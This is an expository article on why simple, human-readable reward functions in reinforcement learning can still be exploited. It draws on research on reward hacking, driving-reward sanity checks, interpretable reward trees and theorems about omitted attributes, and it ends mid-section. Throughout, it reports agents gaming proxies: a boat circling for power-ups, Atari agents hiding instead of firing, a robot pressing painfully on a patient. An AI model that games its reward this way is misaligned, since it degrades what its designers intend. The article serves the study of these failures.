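# Optimization pressure against simple, readable reward functions

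## Readable rewards and what happens when an agent maximizes one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule called the reward function turns the outcome into a number, and training makes the behavior that earns high numbers more frequent. Some reward functions are large neural networks, which nobody can follow step by step. Readable rewards are short enough for a person to read in full, such as a weighted sum of a few measurements, a small decision tree, a short program or a checklist. Engineers write them by hand for robots and driving software, and language model developers use them to reward a model for passing unit tests or matching the known answer to a math problem.

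A person can read a simple reward function, agree with every line, and still get behavior nobody wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites the example of a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. This kind of failure is called reward hacking.

### Agents, policies and returns

The standard vocabulary comes from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), whose chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates it with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The program that makes the robot's decisions is the agent. Everything outside that program is the environment, usually including the robot's own motors. At each step the agent observes a state, which in this example is only whether the battery's charge is high or low. It then takes an action: search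 for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to base and recharge. The environment produces a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. The robot gets +1 for each can and −3 each time its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in every state. The return is the total reward over a run. Designers often include a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. Training searches for a policy that maximizes the expected return, which is the average return over chance events.

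It also helps to describe a policy by where it spends its time. The occupancy measure of a policy, written η, lists how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, build their analysis on a short identity for the expected return J of a policy under a reward R:

J = Σ η(s, a) · R(s, a)

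The sum runs over all pairs of a state s and an action a, so expected return is linear in the occupancy measure. Without discounting, a policy that averages ten cans and one rescue a day has an expected return of 10 − 3 = 7, while one that averages fourteen cans and three rescues has an expected return of 14 − 9 = 5. The identity holds for any reward that depends on the state and the action, including one that a neural network computes. Linear rewards are a narrower class, in which the reward is a sum of features (named, measurable quantities such as speed), each multiplied by a fixed weight.

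The identity implies that the robot's tenth can adds exactly as much reward as its first, unless the state includes a count of cans and the reward refers to that count.

### Proxy reward and true reward

The −3 for a rescue is somebody's estimate of how bad a rescue is. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, treat reward in general as a proxy for the real quality of behavior. The agent trains on the proxy reward, while the true reward is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. An exploit is behavior that scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the true reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use "reward hacking" to mean that optimization systematically moves a model toward outputs that maximize the proxy while degrading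 the true objective.

How far the model moves depends on optimization pressure, which is how thoroughly the training or search process seeks higher proxy reward. Karwowski and colleagues use two methods to adjust this pressure. In one, the agent receives a bonus with weight α for acting unpredictably, and they define the pressure as e^(−α). When α is very large, the pressure is near 0 and the agent acts nearly at random. As α approaches 0, the pressure approaches 1 and the policy approaches the one that earns the most proxy reward.

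A developer can apply optimization pressure without any training by drawing n answers from a fixed language model and keeping the one with the highest score. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a larger n can expose rarer errors in the scoring.

### A courier robot and three ways to reward it

Take an invented courier robot that carries parcels through a building. It chooses a speed v and a clearance c, the distance it keeps from obstacles, each on a scale from 0 to 3. Faster driving leaves less room, so v + c can be at most 4. The owner wants v = 2 and c = 2, or (2, 2) for short: a brisk pace with comfortable room. But the owner has never put this wish into numbers, and the agent needs numbers to train on. The owner might try a weighted sum:

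reward = 3v + 2c

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives a procedure for building a reward as a weighted sum of measurable outcomes, such as trip duration and cost. Shi and Knox chose this linear form partly because people can interpret it. Only the ratio of the weights affects behavior, so 6v + 4c leads to the same behavior as 3v + 2c.

The owner could instead write a reward tree, which runs through threshold tests and ends in a leaf with a fixed value. This one has three leaves:

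```
Is clearance at least 1?
    no:  reward 0
    yes: is speed at least 2?
        no:  reward 1
        yes: reward 2
```

Bewley and Lecue build trees of this kind automatically from people's judgments about which of two behaviors is better. Each leaf covers a rectangular block of situations, and every situation in the block gets the same reward.

A short program is another option:

```
def reward(v, c):
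    score = v
    if c < 1:
        score = score - 5
    return score
```

Language models can now write such programs. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a model propose Python reward functions from expert demonstrations and revise them over many rounds. They recommend the resulting code because people can inspect and verify it.

All three rules express the same rough wish, and anyone can compute their scores by hand:

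| Speed and clearance | Weighted sum | Tree | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0.5) | 7 | 0 | −3 |

The weighted sum gives the same reward for scraping past obstacles at a brisk speed as for driving slowly with plenty of room, while the tree and the program both rank scraping past last. A careful reader can find this difference before the robot moves, which is an advantage of readable rules over a neural network.

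### Readable, correct and hard to exploit

Being easy to follow, being right, and being safe to maximize are separate properties of a rule, though it is tempting to infer each from the one before it.

Published driving rewards show that a readable rule can be wrong. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the rewards in 19 publications and found near-universal flaws. In 13 of the 19, part of the reward was for a way of driving, such as staying near the center of the lane, rather than for the outcome of the drive. One reward penalized lane changes. That term is easy to read, but it discourages a car from moving over to give room to an unpredictable pedestrian. In 2026, Shi and Knox still describe reward hacking and mismatched preferences as common pitfalls for expert designers. According to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*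 (2026), a coded reward can also be precise as software and still miss the intended behavior, because its variables leave out something important about the task.

A correct reward function can also be unreadable. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) cites a well-known result that, for any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If Φ were an enormous neural network, adding this term to a one-line reward would make the reward function impossible to follow without changing the optimal behavior.

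If a reward ranked every possible policy exactly as its owner would, an agent could not exploit it, but nobody can check every possible policy. In practice, people call a reward correct when it gives the right scores in the situations they have checked, which doesn't rule out exploits in other situations. Michaud and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the reward in a small grid world, where an agent gets 1 for reaching and covering a goal block. The network's scores closely matched the real ones, but when the researchers probed it with altered pictures, they found that it had learned a readable rule that gives 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere and 1 otherwise. The rule worked because covering the block was the only way to make it disappear. The researchers observe that if the grid contained an object that deletes goal blocks, the same rule would reward the agent for going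 to that object.

A reward also doesn't have to be correct to be hard to exploit. One that scores everything the same gives an agent no reason to do anything in particular. Skalse and colleagues offer a more useful example, a robot cleaning a house whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete, but it never scores one set of clean rooms above another that the owner strictly prefers. A reward that counts only the attic does, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward hackable when such a reversal is possible, and they stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking.

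### From the rule to the behavior

A person can read a reward function to see how it scores each outcome, but predicting which outcomes an agent will bring about requires information that the function does not contain.

The courier's weighted sum leaves out the limit v + c ≤ 4. On an open field with no such limit, the best choice under 3v + 2c is (3, 3), full speed with full clearance. Indoors, the limit rules out that choice, so the robot has to give up some speed or clearance. Both the building and the weights determine which it gives up and how much.

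The can-collecting robot shows the same dependence on chance. Suppose a search yields two cans on average. If a low battery survives a search nine times in ten, the expected reward for searching on a low battery is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 on that step. If it survives only three times in ten, the expected reward is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.5. The reward function is the same in both cases, but a sensible policy for one battery may be a poor one for the other.

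How well a reward works also depends on the optimizer. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied a grid world in which an agent must eat as often as possible but can eat only when it is not thirsty. Each reward was a very readable list of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. The researchers trained agents on thousands of these rewards and changed the learning algorithm or its settings. Some rewards that worked well under one setup worked badly under another, and the ranking of rewards in one setup did little to predict the ranking in another. Wahi draws a related distinction between the behavior a method can represent and the behavior a particular optimizer finds. An exploit may exist for years before a better optimizer finds it.

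Booth and colleagues also asked 30 experts in reinforcement learning to write rewards for this world. Of these experts, 53% wrote one whose optimal policy differed significantly from what they intended. The experts tended to treat each number as a grade for how good a situation was, but the algorithm added the numbers up over time. For example, being hungry but not thirsty looks like progress, because the agent can now eat. But if the reward for that state is at least as high as the rewards for states in which the agent has eaten, the optimal policy is to walk to the water and keep drinking.

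This should temper a common argument for studying rewards, that goals tend to be simpler than the means of reaching them. Michaud and colleagues use an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky: a passenger in a strange city can't predict the driver's turns but still knows the car will end up at the airport. The comparison holds for the destination, but an exploit may be in the route, which a reward that counts only arrivals doesn't measure. For driving, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes checking by hand whether a reward encourages undesired behavior as impractical.

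Researchers disagree about what this means for readable rewards. Some argue that they are safer because people can check and correct them before an agent trains on them, a view supported by the work of Bewley and Lecue and of Sapora and colleagues. Others, close to the position of Wang and colleagues, argue that simplicity is the weakness, because a short rule leaves out much of what people care about and an optimizer exploits the omissions. A third group, drawing on results like those of Karwowski and colleagues, blames unlimited maximization, which can produce results the author didn't want from almost any imperfect reward, simple or complex.

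## The case that a readable reward can be checked before training

Supporters of readable rewards argue that a designer can find some mistakes in them by hand, trace each one to a term or a leaf, and correct it before any agent acts on it. To learn what a neural network reward favors, the designer usually has to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does, which is slow and can be dangerous on a physical machine.

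Knox and colleagues list the reward formula that Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka used in 2019 to train a simulated car. Ten times a second, the car earns points for speed, up to 5 points at 5 meters per second, and loses 0.1 points for elapsed time. Steering and leaving the lane also lose points, and a collision loses 10. A car that drives straight ahead at 5 meters per second for three seconds and then hits a wall scores 30 × 4.9 − 10 = 137, while one that stays parked for those three seconds scores −3. Anyone can therefore calculate before training that the reward ranks the crash above staying parked.

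A collision penalty above 150 would rank the three-second drive below the parked car, but a thirty-second drive earns 1,470 points before the crash and needs a penalty above 1,500. The fault lies partly in the speed term, which adds points for as long as the car moves, so the repair involves more than the collision penalty. A reader can find this problem in the formula too.

### Learning a tree that people can still read

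Many rewards are learned from data rather than written by a designer, and a learned reward can contain a mistake that nobody wrote. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, tested whether people could find such mistakes by looking at a learned reward tree. Bewley and Lecue had already learned reward trees from human judgments, but their fitting procedure has several separate stages, and each test in those trees compares a single measurement with a threshold, which is of little use when the input is an image.

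Neural networks learn through many tiny adjustments, each in the direction that reduces error. An ordinary tree gives this method nothing to work with, because a tiny change to a threshold usually changes no outcome at all. Kalra and Brown therefore replaced each yes-or-no test with a probability. At node i, a situation x goes left with probability

p_i(x) = σ(β(w_i · x + b))

Here w_i is a list of weights on the measurements in x, b is an offset, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant β controls how sharply the node separates left from right. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives P_ℓ(x), the chance of reaching leaf ℓ. If that leaf holds the reward r_ℓ, the reward for the situation is an average over all the leaves:

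r(x) = Σ P_ℓ(x) · r_ℓ

The training data are pairs of trajectories, or recorded stretches of behavior, with the better one in each pair labeled. If the tree gives trajectory A a total reward of R(A) and trajectory B a total of R(B), the model predicts that a person will choose A with probability e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)). For example, totals of 3 and 2 give A about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the node weights and the leaf values until the model's predictions fit the labels.

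The finished tree can produce rewards in two ways. The soft output is the average described above, which includes every leaf. The hard output is the value of the most probable leaf alone, so a person can trace each reward to a few left-or-right decisions.

### A missing test in CartPole

In the CartPole task, an agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart along a track. The true reward was 1 for each step on which the pole was within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the track's center, and 0 otherwise. Kalra and Brown recorded agents acting at random, and a program labeled 2,000 pairs of their trajectories according to the true reward. A random agent drops the pole long before the cart runs off the track, so these labels contained very little information about the cart's position.

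The resulting tree had three tests and four leaves. Kalra and Brown drew each test as a heat map over cart position and pole angle. The maps showed that the tree rewarded small pole angles, but they did not clearly mark the limit of 2.4 units. The researchers then trained agents on the tree, on a neural network reward learned from the same labels, and on the true reward. Each run lasted 200 steps, so the highest possible score was 200.

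| Reward used in training | Average score, starting near the center | Average score, starting at the track's edge |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft output | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Tree, hard output | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

From a normal start, an agent trained on the faulty tree did as well as one trained on the true reward. The fault showed only when the agent started at the edge, and the network failed there too. (Its higher average comes from a few good runs; with the extremes trimmed, it scored 8.8.) The tree's omission was visible on the heat maps before training, but the researchers had to train agents to discover the network's.

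### Silent misalignment in Breakout and Beam Rider

Kalra and Brown call this kind of fault silent misalignment. The reward is wrong, but the agent trained on it behaves well in ordinary conditions, so watching the agent doesn't reveal the fault. They found another case in the Atari game Breakout, where the player scores by bouncing a ball into a wall of bricks. Their tree rewarded screens with many missing bricks, and they found no sign that it responded to the hits themselves. In normal play the two go together, because a brick disappears only when the ball hits it. If the game began with half the wall gone, the tree would reward the agent before the agent had done anything.

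The fault in Beam Rider, a game about shooting enemy ships, did change behavior. One test in the tree gave a reward of 1 to screens where a shot was about to hit a ship and 0 to screens where a ship had just blown up. The researchers traced this to a yellow flash that appears both when the player destroys a ship and when the player loses a life. Agents trained on the tree moved to one end of the screen, stayed alive there and never fired. Agents trained on T-REX, a neural network reward learned from the same kind of preference data, did the same thing. The researchers had seen the fault in the tree before training any agents, but they had no comparable warning from the network.

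Beam Rider is the best evidence for this view, because nobody planted the fault and it had real consequences. But the researchers could not read the rule directly, as one can read 3v + 2c. Each test in the Atari trees applies a layer of image filters to four video frames at once. To interpret a test, the researchers sorted game screens by their probability of taking the left branch and looked at the screens at either end. They inferred the rule from these examples, and another person might have inferred a different one.

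Kalra and Brown describe their results as mixed. In a grid world where the reward depended on handwritten digits from 0 to 3, a small tree with hard output led to 95.3% of the best possible return, against 99.5% for a neural network, and its heat maps showed recognizable pen strokes. With all ten digits, a deeper tree still led to 92.9%, but Kalra and Brown found it hard to tell how it sorted the digits. In both Atari games, the best average score for a tree came from soft output. In Beam Rider, the best soft version averaged 237 points and the best hard version 189. Soft output did not win every matched comparison, however. It mixes all the leaves, so the agents that scored best learned from rewards that nobody could trace to a single leaf.

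### Eight checks for a handwritten reward

A person has to look closely at a heat map to spot a missing test. Knox and colleagues had already proposed a more systematic method in 2021, a set of eight sanity checks for reward functions, which they tried on published driving rewards.

| Check | What the reviewer looks for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of acting rather than for an outcome |
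| Preference order | Two trajectories that the reward ranks the opposite way from people |
| Indifference point | A level of risk that the reward accepts and people would not |
| Learnable loophole | Bad behavior in trained agents that the reward encourages |
| Missing attribute | An outcome people care about that no term measures |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms that measure the same outcome |
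| Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until the trained agent performed well |
| Incomplete description | Unstated details, such as when a run ends |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, while failing one of the last four is only a warning. For instance, a reward that penalizes both collisions and repair bills counts the damage to the car twice, which may or may not matter. Only the loophole check requires watching a trained agent.

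For the preference-order check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway through its trip with a car that never leaves its parking space. They could estimate both scores for nine published reward functions. Seven of the nine scored the crash higher, including the one by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka.

The other two rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, so the next question was how much crashing they would tolerate in exchange for successful trips. Let G be the total reward for a trip. The indifference point is the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

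G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Knox and colleagues work through an example in which a successful trip scores 10, a parked car −5 and a crash −10. If p is the chance of a successful trip, driving and staying parked have the same expected score when −5 = 10p − 10(1 − p). This gives p = 0.25, or one successful trip for every three crashes. If the route is 1 kilometer long and crashes happen halfway, then for each crash the car covers a third of a kilometer on successful trips and half a kilometer on the failed one, about 0.83 kilometers in total. Under this reward, a car that crashes less often than once every 0.83 kilometers should drive rather than stay parked. The calculation converts the weights into a crash rate that a person can compare with real accident figures.

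None of the nine published rewards required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for those drivers and still be acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, but the others were for ordinary driving.

An agent that is just starting to learn to drive crashes constantly, so a realistically heavy collision penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty gradually to its proper value as the agent improves. Either way, they want the designer to write down the true reward separately from whatever helps the agent learn.

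Checks like these can also reveal problems in a term that looks sensible. Suppose a car earns reward in proportion to how much of its route it completes. One car always stops halfway, while another finishes half of its trips and never sets out on the rest. Both have the same expected reward, but Knox and colleagues would much rather ride in the second.

The formula alone was rarely enough for these calculations, which also depend on details such as the length of the route, the time limit and the events that end a run. Even a readable formula is hard to check when the paper leaves such details out. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely described its whole setup thoroughly, and they had to write to the researchers behind the other nine.

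Readability also doesn't ensure that anyone checks the reward. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* found that several driving rewards still left out passenger comfort. It also noted that a car can earn common kinds of progress reward while driving away from its destination. The field still had no framework for validating rewards, and the review called for one.

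### Tuning by trial and error

Most designers instead tune their rewards by trial and error. Eight of the groups whose papers Knox and colleagues studied explained how they had arrived at their rewards. Roughly speaking, all eight wrote a linear reward, trained an agent, looked at its behavior, adjusted the weights or the terms, and repeated this until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues suspect they saw no spectacular loopholes in the driving literature because the designers would have noticed them and tuned them away. They worry that weights tuned in one setup may fail in another, as Booth and colleagues later found for some rewards in their grid world.

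Language models have since taken over much of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes a reward as a short program, trains an agent on it, and revises the program based on the results. Most of these programs are weighted sums, and the later rounds mainly adjust the weights, much as the human designers did. In one run on a button-pressing task, a model wrote eight rewards that all passed an automatic check before training. The success rates of the agents trained on them ranged from 0% to 89%, so passing the check was weak evidence that a reward would work.

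Some of these systems also screen rewards for quality. CARD, for example, keeps trajectories from earlier rounds and tests whether a new reward ranks the successful ones above the failures. This automates the preference-order check of Knox and colleagues, and it can reject a bad candidate without a training run. The check covers only the kinds of success and failure that earlier agents produced. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one simulated robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

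### Choosing the terms and weights in advance

Two methods from 2026 are meant to replace this tuning with a procedure that finishes before training starts. In Shi and Knox's method, the designer first asks why each goal matters. Avoiding traffic and avoiding construction both turn out to be about saving time, so the reward should measure trip duration. The designer then maps which measurements cause which others and removes overlapping terms by looking for the set that takes the least effort to measure and still accounts for everything of interest.

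The last step sets the weights by asking someone to choose between invented outcomes. Suppose the owner of the courier robot prefers a speed of 1 with a clearance of 2 to a speed of 2 with a clearance of 0.5. If a is the weight on speed and b the weight on clearance, this means a + 2b > 2a + 0.5b, so b must be more than two thirds of a. The weights 3 and 2 used earlier are on that boundary, which is why the weighted sum gave both outcomes 7 points. Each answer rules out some of the remaining weights, and the method chooses the next question to cut what is left roughly in half. It therefore needs fairly few questions to set the weights for a handful of terms, and the answers never contradict one another.

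Shi and Knox offer this method as theory and report no experiments. They expect it to reduce reward hacking because the terms measure outcomes that people named as goals. Where an agent could game a measurement, they advise using several for the same goal, so that gaming all of them would require something close to the intended behavior. That advice is in tension with the earlier step, which removes overlapping measurements.

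*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tested a similar idea in simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and highway traffic. One language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator, and they agree on a small set of features, such as the share of the population in critical condition. The method then generates pairs of hypothetical outcomes that differ in at most two features, collects a preference for each pair, and fits the feature weights. In the version closest to practical use, a language model supplies the preferences after reading a description of the goals.

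To judge the results, they used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a score that Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. When there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs of trajectories that the reward and a person rank the same way, minus the number they rank differently, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1. In one of their examples, a driving reward matches a person's ranking on five pairs out of six, which gives (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. On the sixth pair, the reward ranks driving with a 10% chance of a crash above staying parked. The score weights all pairs equally, so it doesn't reflect how serious this disagreement is.

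On an insulin task that put the patient's health first, the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues produced rewards that scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the whole reward directly from the same description. On a traffic task that balanced speed against safe distances, the new method scored close to 0 and direct writing again scored 0.27. The researchers tested the rewards on trajectories from agents that were being trained on the true reward, and did not train any agents on the new rewards. A high score therefore shows that a reward ranks fairly ordinary behavior correctly, but the tests did not cover the strange behavior that an optimizer might find by pursuing the new reward.

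### Did the experts already know where to look?

One objection to this evidence is that the people who found the flaws were specialists who already suspected them. The objection is reasonable for CartPole, because Kalra and Brown knew that their data contained little information about the cart's position and that the true reward had two conditions, so they knew which test to look for. A missing term is harder to notice than a wrong one, because the reader has to think of it unprompted. The objection is weaker for Beam Rider, where the researchers noticed something odd and then worked out the cause, although they did know the rules of the game.

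Knox and colleagues' checks partly answer the objection, since a reviewer can compare a crash with a parked car without already suspecting a flaw. But someone still has to choose that comparison, and the people who chose this one had thought hard about driving.

Muslimani and colleagues tested how well practitioners can choose between reward functions by reading them. They showed 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning pairs of rewards for the hungry-and-thirsty grid world that Booth and colleagues had used, along with an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. For each pair, participants picked the reward they thought would train the better agent. Without further help, they chose correctly 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. One called it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" the result. When they could also see each reward's alignment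 score, they chose correctly 93% of the time. Three participants made no mistakes even without the score, so reading works for some people, at least on rewards this small.

The alignment score and the preference-order check both require only the total reward for each trajectory, which a neural network can supply as easily as a weighted sum can. This weakens the case for readability in one respect, but a readable reward still has the advantage of showing what to change when a comparison goes wrong.

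In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) studied that kind of repair by asking 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a linear reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, using an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips. Everyone could see the total reward for each clip, and six also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on the final rewards of those six landed on the pad an average of 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were small, though the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042). Participants could get feedback on a change without training an agent, and each weight had a name and a plain meaning. Even so, they adjusted their weights an average of 44 times with the score, and 50 times without it, before they were satisfied.

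## The case that simplicity is itself the weakness

No setting of those eight weights could have rewarded an agent for something none of the eight terms measured. People who see simplicity as the problem start here. The things a short reward leaves out still take time, space or effort, so under enough optimization pressure an agent gives them up to get more of what it is rewarded for.

The courier robot's reward, 3v + 2c, covers speed and clearance but leaves out how gently the robot handles parcels. If throwing parcels through doorways lets the robot keep up its speed, throwing them earns a higher reward. Someone who checks each term in the formula will find nothing wrong.

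*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyzes rewards by how much information they contain about the designer's wishes. If an agent's reward depends on those wishes only through a k-bit message from the designer, it contains at most k bits of information about them. A 500-character program, at 8 bits per character, contains at most 4,000 bits. The paper gives conditions under which a very capable agent that pursues a fixed reward for outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies a prohibitively large amount of information. A catastrophe here is a result below a safety threshold, which is set no higher than what an agent could achieve while knowing nothing. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The results cover learned rewards as well as handwritten ones, so a longer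 reward is safer only if the extra length carries information about what the designer wants.

### Attributes that compete for the same resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model of what happens to the things a reward leaves out. An attribute in their model is anything about the world that a person values, whether or not the reward measures it. A state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes, s1 to sL. The person's utility U(s) serves as the true reward and rises whenever any attribute rises.

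A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible. C rises with every attribute, so once the resources run out, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

The person gives the robot a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes. The robot then changes the world gradually, always within the constraint, and its proxy score approaches the highest possible value. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot works.

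Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply this to a service that recommends content. The designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The last two are hard to measure, so the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose, with invented starting values and floors of 0, that revenue and engagement begin at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each. If the service shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, it passes through these states:

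| Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A designer who checked early would see the proxy and the utility rising together. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's run, utility also rose at first, then leveled off and fell quickly. It ended below its starting value whichever pair of attributes the proxy contained.

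### Why omitted attributes fall to their floor

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 concerns any proxy that is continuous and rises with every attribute it names. If the robot's changes settle down to some final state, then every omitted attribute in that state is at its floor. The proof supposes the opposite and finds a contradiction:

1. Suppose an omitted attribute settles at a value above its floor.
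2. Lower it slightly. Since C rises with every attribute, this frees some of the resource.
3. Use the freed resource to raise a named attribute. C is continuous, so a small enough increase stays within the constraint.
4. The proxy does not depend on the omitted attribute, so its score loses nothing in step 2 and gains in step 3.
5. The new state therefore scores higher than the final one. But the robot's score approaches the highest possible value, so no state can score higher than the final one.

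Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this result may not be bad for the person. Suppose there are two attributes, the person's utility is s1 + s2, and the constraint is s1 + s2 ≤ 0. The world starts at (0, 0), the proxy is s1, and s2 can fall to −5. The robot ends at (5, −5), where utility is still 0 because s1 rose by one unit for each unit that s2 fell.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the trade must become a bad one. For every level of utility u, however low, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which means that the set contains its boundary and that no attribute can increase or decrease without limit within it. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. This typically happens when each further unit of an attribute is worth less than the last or takes more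 to obtain.

The theorem states that the condition is necessary and sufficient for the following result. For every utility level u, every continuous increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute, and every attribute it omits, optimizing the proxy eventually lowers utility to u or below if that attribute's floor is low enough.

The harmful direction has a short proof. Because the set of acceptable states is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. If the floor is low enough, we can lower an omitted attribute of that state and raise a named one, as in the proof of Theorem 1. The new state scores higher than every acceptable state, so it lies outside the set, as does any state that scores at least as high. A robot whose score approaches the maximum must therefore leave the set too.

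The one-for-one swap above does not meet the condition, because the states with s1 + s2 between u and 0 form a strip that goes on forever. A small change to the constraint produces a different result. Keep utility as s1 + s2, the proxy as s1 and the start at (0, 0), but let the constraint be

exp(s1) + exp(s2) ≤ 2

The start is now the best possible state. If s2 can fall to −1, the robot lowers it that far, which leaves exp(s1) = 2 − exp(−1) ≈ 1.63 and so s1 ≈ 0.49. Utility is then 0.49 − 1 = −0.51. Lower floors make the outcome worse:

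| Lowest possible s2 | Final proxy score, s1 | Final utility, s1 + s2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| −1 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| −5 | 0.69 | −4.31 |
| −20 | 0.69 | −19.31 |

The proxy score can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.693, while the loss has no limit. At the start, s2 falls as fast as s1 rises. By the time s2 reaches −5, it is falling almost 300 times as fast as s1 is rising, and a proxy that omits s2 does not measure this decline.

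The form of the proxy makes no difference to these numbers. The highest score stays at the same state if s1 is replaced by its cube, by exp(s1), or by a huge neural network whose output rises with s1. The theorem also applies to a reward that names a thousand attributes but omits one that matters. The reward s1 + s2 is about as easy to read as s1, and in this example it is exactly right. The theorems are therefore arguments against omitting attributes that matter, however readable the reward is, and against simplicity only to the extent that a short rule has room for fewer attributes.

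A reward can include every attribute people care about and still be too simple. Neth (2026) made this criticism of the model, and *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) followed it up by studying proxies that rise with every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. When the set of possible states is bounded, maximizing such a proxy avoids waste, because it leads to an efficient state, where raising one attribute means lowering another. But if people would find even one efficient state very bad, some proxy of this kind leads there. In the paper's example, a restaurant's agent is rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet it serves as many meals as possible with no satisfaction at all.

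### Tasks that break the assumptions

Theorem 1 depends on step 2, in which lowering an omitted attribute frees something useful. But in many tasks, lowering some omitted attributes hurts the rewarded ones. The courier's reward leaves out the condition of its wheels, but worn wheels slow the robot, so an agent that maximizes speed has a reason to look after them, though it has no such reason to look after the parcels. Lowering the condition of the wheels frees nothing, so the proof fails for that attribute.

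How much the person loses from an omission depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall. When s2 could fall only to −0.1, the person lost 0.01, which hardly matters. If the building's doors stay locked, the robot can damage a parcel but can't lose it in the street. That limit depends more on the building than on the formula.

The proxy must also rise with every increase in the attributes it includes. A weighted sum with positive weights does, but the courier's reward tree does not, since it gives 2 points for any speed of at least 2 with a clearance of at least 1. Once the robot is in that leaf, sacrificing parcels for more speed neither raises nor lowers its reward.

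Finally, the robot in the model pursues one proxy forever and gets arbitrarily close to the maximum. In practice, designers stop training and change rewards that work badly. Marklund and colleagues observe that most known cases of reward hacking have been benign and that designers could usually fix them by modifying the objective, but they worry about agents capable enough to cause a catastrophe before anyone fixes the objective.

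### Hackable pairs and simplifications

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a severe conclusion from strong assumptions about resources. Skalse and colleagues assumed almost nothing about the environment and reached a milder conclusion that applies far more widely. In their formal definition, two rewards with expected returns J1 and J2 are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′)

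They also define what it means to simplify a reward safely. A simplification turns at least one strict ranking between two policies into a tie, but never reverses a ranking or breaks an existing tie.

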